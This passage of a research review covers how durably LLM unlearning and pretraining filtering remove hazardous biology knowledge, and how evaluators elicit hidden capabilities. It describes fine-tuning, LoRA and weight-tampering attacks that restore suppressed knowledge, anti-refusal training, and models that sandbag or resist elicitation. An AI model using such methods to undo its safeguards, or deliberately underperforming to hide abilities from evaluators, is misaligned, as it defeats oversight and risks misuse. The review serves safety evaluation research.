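Curves can also rise suddenly as the amount of training data grows. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) describes a model trained to lose a deceptive behaviour. After further training on ten examples of the behaviour, the model showed it in only 2% to 3% of new cases. After 25 examples, it did so in 88.3%.

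The choice of training data matters as much as the amount. *BLUR* (2025) found that even text with little relevance to the forgotten subject brought back some of the answers, and that more relevant text brought back more. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), however, text with similar sentence structure restored more than text on the same topic. These findings may be compatible, since text on the same topic often has a similar structure. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* also found that LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, recovered knowledge faster than retraining the whole network. A tester who tries only full retraining could therefore overestimate how much training is needed to recover the knowledge.

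### Three probes on the same models

Training on an unrelated subject also avoids teaching the model the answers. A small independent experiment in 2026 trained six versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on school mathematics problems. Each version had been unlearned on WMDP's biology material by a different method. The experiment also tried two ways of removing directions from the models' activations.

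The first was the refusal direction, to check whether the unlearned models were just refusing to answer. Only one model, trained with a variant of RMU, had a clear refusal direction. Removing it cut refusals of harmful requests from 98% to zero, but the WMDP score didn't improve. In that model, at least, unlearning and refusal work by different mechanisms.

The second direction was the average difference between the original and unlearned models' activations on biology text. The table compares WMDP biology scores after removing this direction with those after training on mathematics. The original model scored 73.2%.

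| Unlearning method | After unlearning | Direction removed | Trained on mathematics | Change in MMLU after mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.0% | 53.9% | 69.5% | −3.3 |
| RMU variant (ILU-RMU) | 34.3% | 57.9% | 57.8% | −5.9 |
| NPO | 26.6% | 56.4% | 49.3% | −1.8 |
| NPO variant (NPO-ILU) | 27.2% | No clear recovery | 44.3% | +2.4 |
| "I don't know" training (IDK-AP) | 34.9% | 42.1% | 40.4% | −6.2 |
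| Gradient ascent with retain-set training | 26.4% | No clear recovery | 54.1% | +29.8 |

Training the RMU model on mathematics problems restored about 92% of the accuracy it had lost. The problems contain no virology, so the model must have kept most of its knowledge of it. Łucki and colleagues had found something similar after fine-tuning on a handful of biology examples, which are much closer to the subject.

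The gradient-ascent result is harder to interpret because the mathematics training repaired a broken model. The model's MMLU score rose from 24.9% to 54.7%, and its biology score may have risen as part of the same general recovery.

Multiple-choice scores also exaggerated the recovery. The experimenter read a sample of the written answers that had become correct after the direction was removed. The model's reasoning supported the right choice in only 40% of them for RMU and 47% for its variant. The other answers contradicted themselves or gave no support for the chosen letter. But even among answers that had been correct all along, only 63% for RMU and 60% for its variant had sound reasoning, so unlearning had damaged the models' writing in general. The NPO model wrote nonsense even after its score rose. The samples were small, but they suggest that recovering a benchmark score this way may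 not recover equally useful help.

*Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) also used mathematics training but found the opposite ranking. RMU's score on the forgotten material was only 0.32 afterwards, compared with 0.60 for NPO, whereas in the 2026 experiment RMU recovered far more than NPO. The models and settings probably differed, so neither ranking can be assumed to hold elsewhere.

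### How small changes in a test alter its result

*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) showed how fragile such results can be. It re-tested two defences against fine-tuning, TAR and RepNoise. RepNoise pushes a model's activations on harmful material towards random noise.

TAR's developers reported that two fine-tuning attacks did not restore WMDP biology scores at all and a third restored them only partly. Qi and colleagues ran the same three attacks five times each with different random seeds. The best run of each attack scored above 60%, close to the original model's accuracy. The published results were within the range Qi and colleagues observed, but an attacker can repeat a failed attempt and keep the best model.

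Other small changes had large effects too:

- A standard, widely used training program generally made the attacks more reliable than the defences' own code.
- Raising the learning rate more gradually at the start, and lowering it later, made an unreliable attack on TAR succeed consistently.
- Putting questions in the model's usual chat format, and reading its whole reply instead of the first letter's logits, raised an early TAR model's score from about 25% to more than 45% without any training.

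The second change helps explain why TAR had seemed durable. Qi and colleagues suspect that very large weight updates at the start of fine-tuning damaged the TAR model before it could recover any knowledge. Smaller initial updates avoided this. The defence had made one way of training unstable, but the knowledge was still there. Training on the retain set alone also restored most of the score.

As with ELM, TAR's main result was an average that hid a successful attack. Of the 28 attacks averaged, 20 were variations on fine-tuning with the same biology dataset. Only two used LoRA, which broke the defence.

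### What should count as removed

Even after these findings, removal can still be defined by how much effort it takes to recover the knowledge. That effort has to be measured using the attack that needs the least effort of any found so far, and the never-taught model used for comparison has to receive the same training. A fixed number of steps or examples is not a suitable threshold, because the model with the deceptive behaviour would have passed a test that stopped at ten examples.

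Lee and colleagues use a relative scale that avoids this problem:

robustness = (*P* − *P*ᵤ) / (*P*ₙ − *P*ᵤ)

Here *P* is the model's score on the forgotten material after retraining. *P*ᵤ and *P*ₙ are the scores, after the same retraining, of a model with ordinary unlearning and a model that was never taught the material. A value of 0 means the knowledge is as easy to restore as after ordinary unlearning, and 1 means it is as hard to restore as it would be to teach for the first time.

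Values above 1 don't indicate more thorough removal. In *UNO* (2025), which tested image generators, unlearned models recovered handwritten digits less readily than a model trained without them, but recovered features of faces more readily. The comparison model had never learned the digits, so something other than missing knowledge must have slowed the unlearned models' training. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) makes slow relearning a goal of unlearning. That may be useful protection, but it makes slow relearning weaker evidence that the knowledge is gone.

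Fast relearning also doesn't prove that the knowledge survived. If someone deleted only the founding year of the World Health Organization, the model's other knowledge of the organisation would help it relearn the date. This is a good reason to compare it with a model that was never taught the date but has the same surrounding knowledge. Testing facts held out of the retraining also helps, because surrounding knowledge can speed up learning but can't supply an arbitrary year.

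A reasonable threshold for removal is that the unlearned model's recovery curve matches the never-taught model's, within the margin of error, under every attack tried. The unlearned model should also do no better than the never-taught model on held-out facts. No method in Deeb and Roger's experiments met this threshold for knowledge from pretraining. Even a method that did could leave some knowledge in place, because their margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points is enough to hide correct answers to roughly 7% of the questions.

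For the largest models, it is usually too expensive to train a copy that was never taught the hazardous knowledge, so a tester can only report which attacks failed. Qi and colleagues compare this to how safes are rated. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe withstood an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes, but it doesn't cover other tools or longer attempts.

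## Can a model be trained so that hazardous knowledge is absent or can be cut out?

If a developer keeps hazardous text out of pretraining, the model has nothing to unlearn afterwards. It resembles a model that was never taught the hazardous knowledge, which is the standard researchers use to judge removal, and anyone who wants it to have that knowledge must teach it. Other methods let a model learn from hazardous text but confine what it learns to parts of the network that the developer can delete. Most of these methods require training a model from scratch, and all of them risk removing useful knowledge along with the hazardous knowledge.

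### Filtering the training text

The fullest public test of filtering is by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, a collaboration between the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. They searched more than 400 million documents in two stages:

1. A program looks for about 6,000 terms that are common in papers on dangerous biology and rare elsewhere. A language model compiled the list from the 24,453 papers in WMDP's biology forget set. Documents with fewer than two of the terms stay in the training data.
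2. A small classifier reads the documents with two or more terms and decides which to remove.

The first stage only matches words, so the whole process added less than 1% to the computing that training required.

The researchers tried a strong filter and a weak one. The strong filter removed every document the word list caught, without using the classifier. This was 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.36% in a shorter final stage with more specialised text. The weak filter did the same in the main stage but used the classifier in the final stage, where it removed 4.96%. They then trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering. The models were otherwise identical, so differences in their knowledge come from the filter.

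The effect of filtering was hard to measure because choosing the longest answer to every WMDP biology question scores 46%, and the unfiltered model scored only about 50%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore made two harder versions of the test. The first has 868 questions and excludes those that three other models could answer from the options alone. The second has 1,076 questions and scores each answer's probability separately, so the options never appear side by side. On the first version, filtered models scored lower than the unfiltered model but higher than models with circuit breakers, which disrupt a model's processing of harmful material. On the second, filtered models scored at chance.

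Filtering hardly changed general ability. According to EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a summary of the project for a wider audience, the strong filter slightly lowered MMLU scores and the weak one didn't notably reduce performance. But the researchers excluded virology and medical genetics from their general tests because those subjects overlap with WMDP. The results therefore don't show how filtering affected the harmless subjects closest to the ones it targeted.

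### Teaching a filtered model

The researchers attacked the filtered models by fine-tuning them on WMDP's forget set for about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. Scores rose, but EleutherAI reports that they stayed noticeably below the unfiltered model's. A model with circuit breakers returned to its original level after a small part of the same training. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles also defeated the circuit breakers but didn't change the filtered models' scores. Unrelated text can't supply knowledge a model never had, but it can uncover hidden knowledge, as mathematics problems did for an RMU model.

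Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that a run of ten thousand steps costs about $50 and that reversing the filter costs less than $100. A full reversal would presumably cost more than the run did, since the filtered models never caught up with the unfiltered one. Even so, computing is a weak barrier. Getting the text is a bigger obstacle, because the attacker needs thousands of relevant papers, whereas five examples were enough to restore most of an RMU model's knowledge.

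Maiwald and colleagues found much the same with models trained on protein sequences. Removing viral proteins from the training data of models with up to 3 billion parameters made the models worse at predicting viral proteins but barely affected their predictions of other proteins. Fine-tuning on the removed sequences restored the lost performance and cost at most about $80.

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) reports a much lower figure for filtered language models. The team filtered medical documents, as a harmless stand-in for hazardous ones, out of the training data of a model with about a billion parameters. Training the filtered model on only 0.1 million tokens of medical papers then brought its average prediction error on such papers down to the unfiltered model's. The gap between 0.1 million tokens and 305 million is probably due in large part to what each team measured. A model can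 lower its average error by learning the vocabulary and style of medical papers, long before it learns enough facts to pass an exam.

Glarou and Jaggi also combined filtering with unlearning during pretraining. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step of gradient ascent on the most medical of the removed documents. The attacker then needed 2.09 million tokens, about 20 times as many as with filtering alone, but still only 0.01% of the amount used in pretraining. Applying RMU to the filtered model after pretraining raised the requirement to only 0.15 million tokens.

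The twentyfold increase is useful protection but weak evidence of deeper removal, since the filtered model had already learned little medicine.

### Information supplied in the prompt

Filtering the training data keeps facts out of a model, but the model can still use those facts when they appear in the prompt. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues generated 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers. Filtered models scored near chance when given only the question, but did almost as well as the unfiltered model when the prompt also included the abstract.

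Many AI systems can now search the web, so a model trained on filtered data may still find the information that was filtered out. Circuit breakers blocked this route in the experiment, but no combination of defences stopped an attacker who first fine-tuned the model and then supplied the abstracts.

The researchers point out that someone who can find the right text with a search tool can also read it without a model's help. This limits the harm for simple factual questions, but it is less reassuring when the person couldn't understand the text alone. A company that controls access to its model could even make use of the weakness by connecting a filtered model to a database of sensitive papers for vetted users only.

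### What filters miss and what they take with them

A document filter has to keep or reject a whole document, even if only one paragraph is about the unwanted subject, so unwanted text can remain in the documents it keeps. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* cites the early example of GPT-2, which learned some French from stray phrases in its English training documents.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* tests hiding individual medical tokens during training while keeping the rest of each document. For the same loss of medical knowledge, this damaged knowledge of biology less than removing whole documents did. In the largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, an unfiltered model needed about 1/7,000 of the training to match the token-filtered model's medical predictions, and about 1/30 to match the document-filtered model's.

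Despite both figures, the filtered models may still have known some medicine, because a model can learn a good deal about a subject from related ones. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained one small model on children's stories about many topics and others with some topics left out. A model trained without stories about deadlines still predicted them as well as the full model had after 65% of its training, because most of what makes a story predictable isn't specific to deadlines.

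Filtering out one subject also weakens a model's knowledge of neighbouring subjects, because the filter removes material they share. In Glarou and Jaggi's billion-parameter model, document filtering raised the error on the correct answers to questions about medicine, the intended target, by 1.27. The error rose by 0.44 for biology questions, about a third as much, and by 0.03 for general questions. Hazardous virology and vaccine research overlap at least as closely as medicine and biology, so a filter strict enough to remove hazardous virology will probably weaken a model's knowledge of vaccine research.

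### Confining knowledge to removable modules

Filtering produces one model with one set of abilities. As Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* explains, a developer who also wants a version that can discuss advanced virology with a vetted biosecurity laboratory has to train a second model, which is extremely expensive at the frontier.

Gradient routing, a method from 2024, trains a model so that its knowledge of a chosen subject can be removed later. Ordinary training uses the gradient to adjust every weight so that the model predicts the current text better. When the text belongs to the chosen subject, gradient routing blocks the changes to most weights. What the model learns about the subject then collects in the few weights that can still change, which the developer can delete.

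GRAM, which Roland and colleagues developed at the company AE Studio with Anthropic, applies this idea to several subjects at once. It adds a small module for each subject to every layer of the network. If *h* is the input to a layer's main block of neurons, the output is

core(*h*) + *m*₁ × module₁(*h*) + *m*₂ × module₂(*h*) + …

where each *m* is 1 if the module is switched on and 0 if it is off. When the model reads about virology, it uses the core and the virology module together, but the virology module does most of the learning. Anthropic describes the general weights as frozen at such moments. In the main experiment they were frozen only about half the time, a compromise that helps the model learn the subject at the price of a less clean separation.

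That experiment used an 800-million-parameter model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Switching off a module reduced the model's ability in that subject about as much as filtering out the text on that subject would have. One training run gave 16 versions of the model, one for each combination of modules.

The removal also resisted fine-tuning about as well as filtering did, while fine-tuning mostly undid an unlearning method. But the fine-tuning used only about half a million tokens, compared with 305 million in *Deep Ignorance*, and Roland and colleagues expect that more fine-tuning would recover some of the knowledge.

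GRAM's clearest advantage appeared when half of the training text had no subject labels. Filtering then removed little, because the unlabelled virology papers went into training with everything else. The filtered models predicted text on the removed subjects as well as the full model had after 85% of its training, compared with 60% for GRAM. This is probably because once a module has specialised in virology, it also absorbs most of what the model learns from unlabelled papers on the subject. Real filters make mistakes, so this advantage matters more than a small one with perfect labels would.

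With complete labels, a simpler approach did about as well as GRAM. The researchers trained a model without the four subjects, then added each one through a removable LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights. Unlike GRAM's modules, the adapters interfered with one another when several were on at once. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any of its Claude models. Nobody yet knows how well the separation would survive the post-training that turns such a model into an assistant.

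### Moving knowledge that a model already has

GRAM has to be in place from the start of pretraining. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called REX that works on finished models with a mixture-of-experts design. Each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. Qwen3.5, one of the three models tested, has 256 experts in each layer and uses eight for each token, plus one that is always on.

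REX first finds the eight experts in each layer that hazardous text uses much more than ordinary text does. It copies them and weakens the originals. Further training on hazardous text changes only the copies, while training on ordinary text changes only the original experts, with the copies switched off. The router learns to send hazardous text to the copies. The developer then removes the copies and applies a light round of RMU to disrupt what remains.

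On Qwen3.5, this lowered the WMDP biology score from 83.2% to 32.4% and the MMLU score from 82.4% to 77.2%. The paper's claim that excision changes MMLU by less than 3 points is correct, but it compares the model with and without the copied experts, after the earlier steps had already lowered its MMLU score.

Jin and colleagues compared REX with nine unlearning methods, several of which severely damaged the model. After 250 million tokens of ordinary fine-tuning, REX had the lowest WMDP score in all six combinations of model and subject. On Qwen3.5 in biology, REX's score rose to 42.8%, while the score for RMU, the best of the nine before fine-tuning, rose from 44.1% to 78.3%.

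That comparison favours REX because the fine-tuning was done while the copied experts were still attached. They absorbed much of the returning knowledge, and the researchers cut them out again before testing. A developer can fine-tune this way before releasing a model, but someone who downloads the released model has no copied experts to attach, so the relevant test is fine-tuning after the cut. The table gives WMDP biology scores at each stage.

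| Version | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2% | 83.4% | 78.9% |
| Copied experts cut out, no RMU | 62.9% | 64.3% | 70.2% |
| Full method | 32.4% | 29.6% | 33.6% |
| Full method, fine-tuned before the final cut | 42.8% | 55.0% | 41.3% |
| Full method, fine-tuned after the cut | 63.0% | 64.6% | 55.7% |
| RMU alone, then fine-tuned | 78.8% | 81.0% | 71.5% |

In Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2, fine-tuning after the cut returned the score almost exactly to its level before RMU. It seems to have restored the knowledge that RMU had hidden, but not the knowledge removed with the experts. After correcting for guessing, about a third of what these two models had known did not return. REX therefore durably removes a modest amount of knowledge and suppresses a larger amount. The fine-tuning text contained no life-science material, so a deliberate attack would probably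 recover more.

Durable removal also lowered scores more in neighbouring subjects. On the ten biology and health subjects in MMLU, Intern-S2 scored 68.2% after REX and 85.8% after RMU alone. In all other subjects, the two versions scored within a percentage point of each other.

### Copying an unlearned model into a new one

Distillation, in which one model learns to copy another's outputs, can make unlearning last without changing the network's design. The Korean experiment by Lee, Foote and colleagues showed that a new model trained from random weights copies the unlearned model's behaviour without acquiring the knowledge hidden in the old weights.

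The researchers turned this into a two-step method that suppresses the knowledge with ordinary unlearning, then distils the resulting model into a fresh one. A developer needs examples of the unwanted material only for the first step. In the language experiment, these examples made up less than 0.01% of the training data, whereas filtering requires a decision about every document.

This method requires training a new model, which might take little extra computing for companies that already distil their models to make them smaller. Others could instead damage the old weights with noise and then repair them, which gave roughly half of filtering's resistance for about 30% of the computing. When the team tried this on WMDP with a two-billion-parameter Gemma model, relearning became harder, but they struggled to restore the model's general ability with the computing they had.

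Distillation can also pass on whatever the first step failed to suppress. A new model that copies the old one's probabilities can learn which answer ranks first, even if the old model rarely wrote it. Shone and Dunlap found that the correct answer still mostly ranked first in 14 unlearned models, so distilling those models might preserve much of the knowledge. Lee, Foote and colleagues saw this kind of leak in a small test. They made a model unlearn stories about trees, but a distilled copy was still easy to retrain.

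### The case for keeping the knowledge

Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, argue that removing hazardous knowledge is the wrong goal for a company that controls access to its model. Hazardous and harmless questions in virology use the same words and concepts. They suggest that a model without the hazardous knowledge can't distinguish the two precisely and will refuse too many harmless questions.

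The Token Inoculation method deliberately teaches the model the hazardous information it must not give out. During further pretraining, a special marker precedes the hazardous sentences. The model then learns to answer hazardous questions when the marker is present and to refuse them when it is absent. The company never supplies the marker to ordinary users, and in the tests, typing it into a question didn't help them get hazardous answers.

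Qwen2.5-14B originally scored 79.2% on WMDP's biology questions and 79.7% on selected MMLU subjects. Refusals count as wrong answers here, so scores can fall below the 25% expected from guessing.

| Method | WMDP biology | MMLU selection |
|---|---|---|
| Token Inoculation | 17.9% | 74.2% |
| Refusal training without the marked answers | 1.9% | 47.9% |
| RMU | 22.9% | 72.7% |

Refusal training alone made the model decline 97 of 166 ordinary virology questions. With Token Inoculation it declined 33.

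To find out whether knowledge was responsible, the researchers varied the share of marked answers that were correct, from 30% to 100%, and trained 24 models. They measured how selective each model's refusals were:

selectivity = 1 − (refusal rate on MMLU / refusal rate on WMDP)

Models that kept more hazardous knowledge refused more selectively, with a correlation of 0.54. This is reasonable evidence that accurate training answers help, but it leaves much of the variation unexplained. It also provides little evidence about filtered models, since every model in the experiment was pretrained on text about the subject. Training on wrong answers may confuse a model's understanding of the subject in ways that leaving the subject out of pretraining would not.

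*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* found that models trained on filtered text learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered model did. The two results could both be right, because a model may need little knowledge to recognise and refuse questions about a whole unfamiliar field, but much more to tell dangerous questions from harmless ones within it.

Token Inoculation is designed to suppress hazardous knowledge rather than remove it. Lee, Han and Yun's claims don't cover attackers who have the weights, and such an attacker would have a model with hazardous answers freshly trained into it. The method suits a service whose operator guards the weights and whose users include many biologists, but it would be a poor choice for an open-weight release. Even a filtered model needs some ability to refuse, because a user can paste the missing information into the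 prompt.

### Larger models

Filtering appears to work better in larger models. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened with size in the experiments on medical text, in Roland and colleagues' models of up to 5 billion parameters, and in the protein models.

A filtered model can still improve as it gets larger, even as it falls further behind an unfiltered one. As the protein models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the correlation between their predictions and the measured effects of mutations in viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering and by 0.071 with it. How dangerous a model is depends on what it can do, and a much larger one has far more related knowledge from which to infer what the filter removed.

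None of these experiments came close to frontier scale. The *Deep Ignorance* models were weaker than other models of their size and had no training as assistants. Several leading developers have said they filter dangerous material out of their pretraining data, but as of 2025, according to O'Brien and colleagues, none had given precise details of what they removed, how much they removed, or how they judged whether the filtering worked.

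## What does a low score from a safety-trained model show about its capabilities?

Developers use dangerous-capability evaluations to find out whether a model could help someone cause serious harm. A safety-trained model that scores badly may lack the ability or may have refused to use it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) reports an extreme case from OpenAI. The release version of gpt-oss-120b scored 0.0 on a biology test with long written answers because it refused the questions. After further training, the model scored above the human expert baseline.

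That training rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests but also included biology problems and practice using a web browser. The gain therefore reflects both ability that refusals had hidden and newly learned skill, as Wallace and colleagues acknowledge.

OpenAI also had to undo refusals to check the effect of its data filtering. It pretrained gpt-oss on about half as much biology text as its o4-mini model. Before comparing the two, it trained o4-mini to stop refusing. Both then scored about the same on biology, as they did on general tests, so halving the text had no clear effect.

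### How refusals lower a score

If only correct answers earn points, a refusal gets the same zero as an answer that is wrong out of ignorance. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) measured accuracy and willingness to answer separately in four models from 2024. They estimated accuracy with WMDP's multiple-choice chemistry questions, which the models almost never refused. To measure willingness, they had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open requests and kept the 39 that a classifier judged unsafe.

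| Model | Multiple-choice accuracy | Open requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% |

Judged only by the open requests, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro would look about equally limited, although o1 knew far more chemistry.

Newer safety training makes suppressed knowledge harder to detect. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes how OpenAI trains models to give cautious, partial help instead of a flat refusal. A search for refusal phrases could miss such an answer, and a grader would give it a low mark for lack of detail. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) sorts replies into helpful compliance, unhelpful compliance, partial refusal and full refusal. Reporting these categories separately would show how many marks a model lost by openly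 refusing, but not whether an unhelpful answer came from missing knowledge or from safety training.

### An evaluation with invented numbers

Suppose a model refuses most questions about how organisations began. An evaluator asks it for 100 short accounts of how organisations were founded and scores each from 0 to 1 against known facts. The evaluator then fine-tunes a copy of the model to stop refusing, using questions on unrelated subjects, and repeats the test. This fine-tuning is a form of elicitation, which means trying to bring out the most a model can do in an evaluation.

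| Original reply | Questions | Average mark | Points | Points after elicitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full refusal | 60 | 0 | 0 | 45 |
| Partial help | 20 | 0.3 | 6 | 14 |
| Full answer | 20 | 0.7 | 14 | 14 |
| Total | 100 | 0.2 | 20 | 73 |

The refusing model scores 20%, and the elicited model scores 73%. Full refusals account for 45 points of the 53-point gap, and partial answers account for the other 8.

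Leaving the refusals out of the average doesn't solve the problem, because the partial answers still count and the score is 20 points from 40 questions, or 50%. Using only the full answers gives 70%, which is close to the elicited score only because the refused questions happen to be about as easy as the others. If the model refused mainly the hardest questions, the same calculation would overstate its ability.

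### Lower and upper bounds

The elicited score of 73% is a lower bound. The model can do at least that well, provided that the fine-tuning didn't teach it the answers. The original 20% is also a lower bound, but a much looser one. If a model's ability is the best score that any method within a given budget could get from it, then

ability ≥ highest score from any method tried

An upper bound on a model's capabilities is harder to establish because it is a claim about methods that nobody has tried. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concludes that current tests can't rule out a given harmful capability. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends that tests meant to set an upper bound on risk use models without safety measures that suppress their abilities. A helpful-only model, which follows instructions but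 hasn't learned to refuse, meets this condition. The paper notes that even then, there will always be some further way to improve the score.

Scores can depend heavily on the elicitation method. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites work by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in which better elicitation made more difference on certain tasks than using a newer version of the model. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) therefore proposes that developers publish capability results as lower bounds and say how they obtained them.

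A failed elicitation proves nothing by itself. It starts to count as evidence when the same method has succeeded on models with hidden abilities that the tester already knows. For each of those models, the tester can calculate

share recovered = (score after elicitation − score before) / (true score − score before)

Suppose a method recovers at least half of the hidden ability in every such model. If it then raises an unfamiliar model's score from 20% to 30%, the true score should be no higher than 40%. This limit holds only if the unfamiliar model hides its ability in much the same way as the others.

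### Password-locked models

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) describes models that perform well only when the prompt contains a password. The researchers fine-tuned a capable model to give good answers when the password was present and to imitate a much weaker model when it was absent. They could then measure the hidden ability with the password and test whether other methods recovered it without the password.

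The four main tasks were programming, competition mathematics, explaining errors in code, and MMLU's multiple-choice questions. On the first three, fine-tuning on a single good answer often recovered most of the hidden performance. One answer can't teach a model to program, so the model must already have been able to. MMLU required a few hundred examples, perhaps because a single-letter answer gives the model much less to learn from than a complete one.

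The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. When the answers came from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked models outperformed Llama 7B but often stayed well below their own hidden ability, however many examples they received. This seriously limits dangerous-capability evaluations, since a model might have skills that nobody available can demonstrate.

For cases with no good examples to train on, Greenblatt and colleagues tried reinforcement learning, which requires only a way to check answers. It recovered most of the hidden ability in programming and in explaining errors. It did worse in mathematics, where the locked model was imitating a model that was very bad at the problems. Reinforcement learning strengthens successful attempts, so it is less effective when almost no attempts succeed.

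The models that Greenblatt and colleagues locked may be easier to unlock than a model that hides its abilities for other reasons. In an experiment with small models, those trained from scratch to be locked needed two to four times as much data to unlock as those locked by fine-tuning. Greenblatt and colleagues also made no special effort to harden their models against clever prompts.

*The Elicitation Game* (2025), by Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues, used password-locked models to compare elicitation methods, including prompts with worked examples, fine-tuning on correct answers, and anti-refusal training, which teaches a model to comply with harmful requests. According to the summary in *Exploration Hacking* (2026), by Jang, Falck and colleagues, methods based on fine-tuning were generally the most effective.

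Hofstätter and colleagues also made a harder test by combining the password lock with circuit breaking. Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that, on programming tasks, the resulting model resisted prompting but not fine-tuning. An evaluator who tried only prompts would have underestimated its capabilities.

### Using attacks on the weights to anticipate other attacks

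Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, asked whether attacks on a model's activations and weights could help predict its vulnerability to prompt attacks not yet invented. They made 64 versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using eight unlearning methods to suppress hazardous biology knowledge, and added one public model. They tried five prompt attacks and six tampering attacks on each. The table gives WMDP biology scores for the best version from four of the methods. The original model scored 70%.

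| Unlearning method | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation rerouting (circuit breakers) | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |

With prompts alone, the circuit-breaker model appears able to answer about 4% of the questions after a correction for guessing. With tampering, the figure is about 55%. TAR resisted tampering best, but its model struggled to write fluent text.

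The fine-tuning attacks used at most 128 examples and 16 updates to the weights. A single update on 64 examples raised the score by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. Training this brief could hardly have taught the models that much biology.

On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much as the best prompt attack. The UK AI Security Institute then supplied a prompt attack that most of the research team had never seen. Fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 models. Fine-tuning therefore gives a good, cautious estimate of what unknown prompts might achieve, but it can't guarantee an upper bound, since it fell short on five models.

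Because the attacks were correlated, adding tampering results to prompt results also improved predictions of the worst prompt attack, raising the correlation from 0.77 to 0.83 in one comparison.

Che and colleagues repeated the experiment with nine versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, eight trained to refuse and one trained to comply. Fine-tuning again tended to do better than prompts, but nine models were too few to establish whether success with one predicted success with the other. Since all nine came from one model, the results may not apply to larger or newer systems.

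### Refusal and deliberate underperformance

A refusal is usually visible in the transcript, but a model can also hide an ability by giving wrong answers that look like honest mistakes. Researchers call this sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. *Propensities Please* (2026) points out that it is hard to detect because the evaluator may not know what the model can do.

One possible check comes from clinical psychology. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) explains that a person who doesn't know the answers to a multiple-choice test should score at chance, while a much lower score suggests that the person knows the answers and is avoiding them. Refusals marked as wrong can also push a score below chance, so an evaluator has to separate them first. The check could also miss deliberate underperformance. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging*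 (2026) reports that Llama-3-8B, when told to underperform, chose answers mainly by their position in the list, which would leave its score near chance.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) used a contest at the UK AI Security Institute to test whether sandbagging could be detected. A red team prepared five models, two of which underperformed unless they received a password. Cedar imitated a much smaller Llama model on many kinds of task, while Oak underperformed only on hacking challenges. A blue team then had to identify the two underperforming models.

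The blue team classified only one of the five models correctly using transcripts, prompts and probes. It got two right when it was allowed to train the models.

Anti-refusal training did not help find the hidden abilities. It cut refusals almost to zero, but scores on most tasks fell. Earlier studies, including *The Elicitation Game*, had used it successfully on password-locked models. Taylor and colleagues note that such studies often trained on requests much closer to the evaluation questions, which may explain the different results. A method that overcomes refusals therefore doesn't reliably expose deliberate underperformance. The same probably applies to a prefill or to steering that changes only an answer's opening words, because a plausible wrong answer doesn't begin with a refusal.

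Fine-tuning on one correct example from the same test worked much better. It always raised Cedar's score above what the model reached with its password. In an analysis after the contest, it raised Oak's score on the hacking challenges by about 35 points, while the password added only 13. Training on other tasks did not improve Oak's hacking score, so an evaluator needs an example from the task being tested.

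This method measures ability better than it detects deception. One honest model gained 10 points on difficult science questions, which made the blue team suspect it. A single demonstration can also supply the answer. Most models became almost perfect at noughts and crosses because their opponent always played the same way, so they could copy the moves in the example.

### Models that resist elicitation

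More recent experiments have produced models that are harder to unlock. Jang, Falck and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B to do badly on WMDP biology questions and then tried to recover its ability with reinforcement learning. When the model had learned to pick any wrong answer, its accuracy rose from 25% to more than 50%. When it had learned always to pick the shortest answer, its accuracy didn't improve. Reinforcement learning compares several attempts at a question and makes the better ones more likely, so it can't improve a model whose attempts are all the same.

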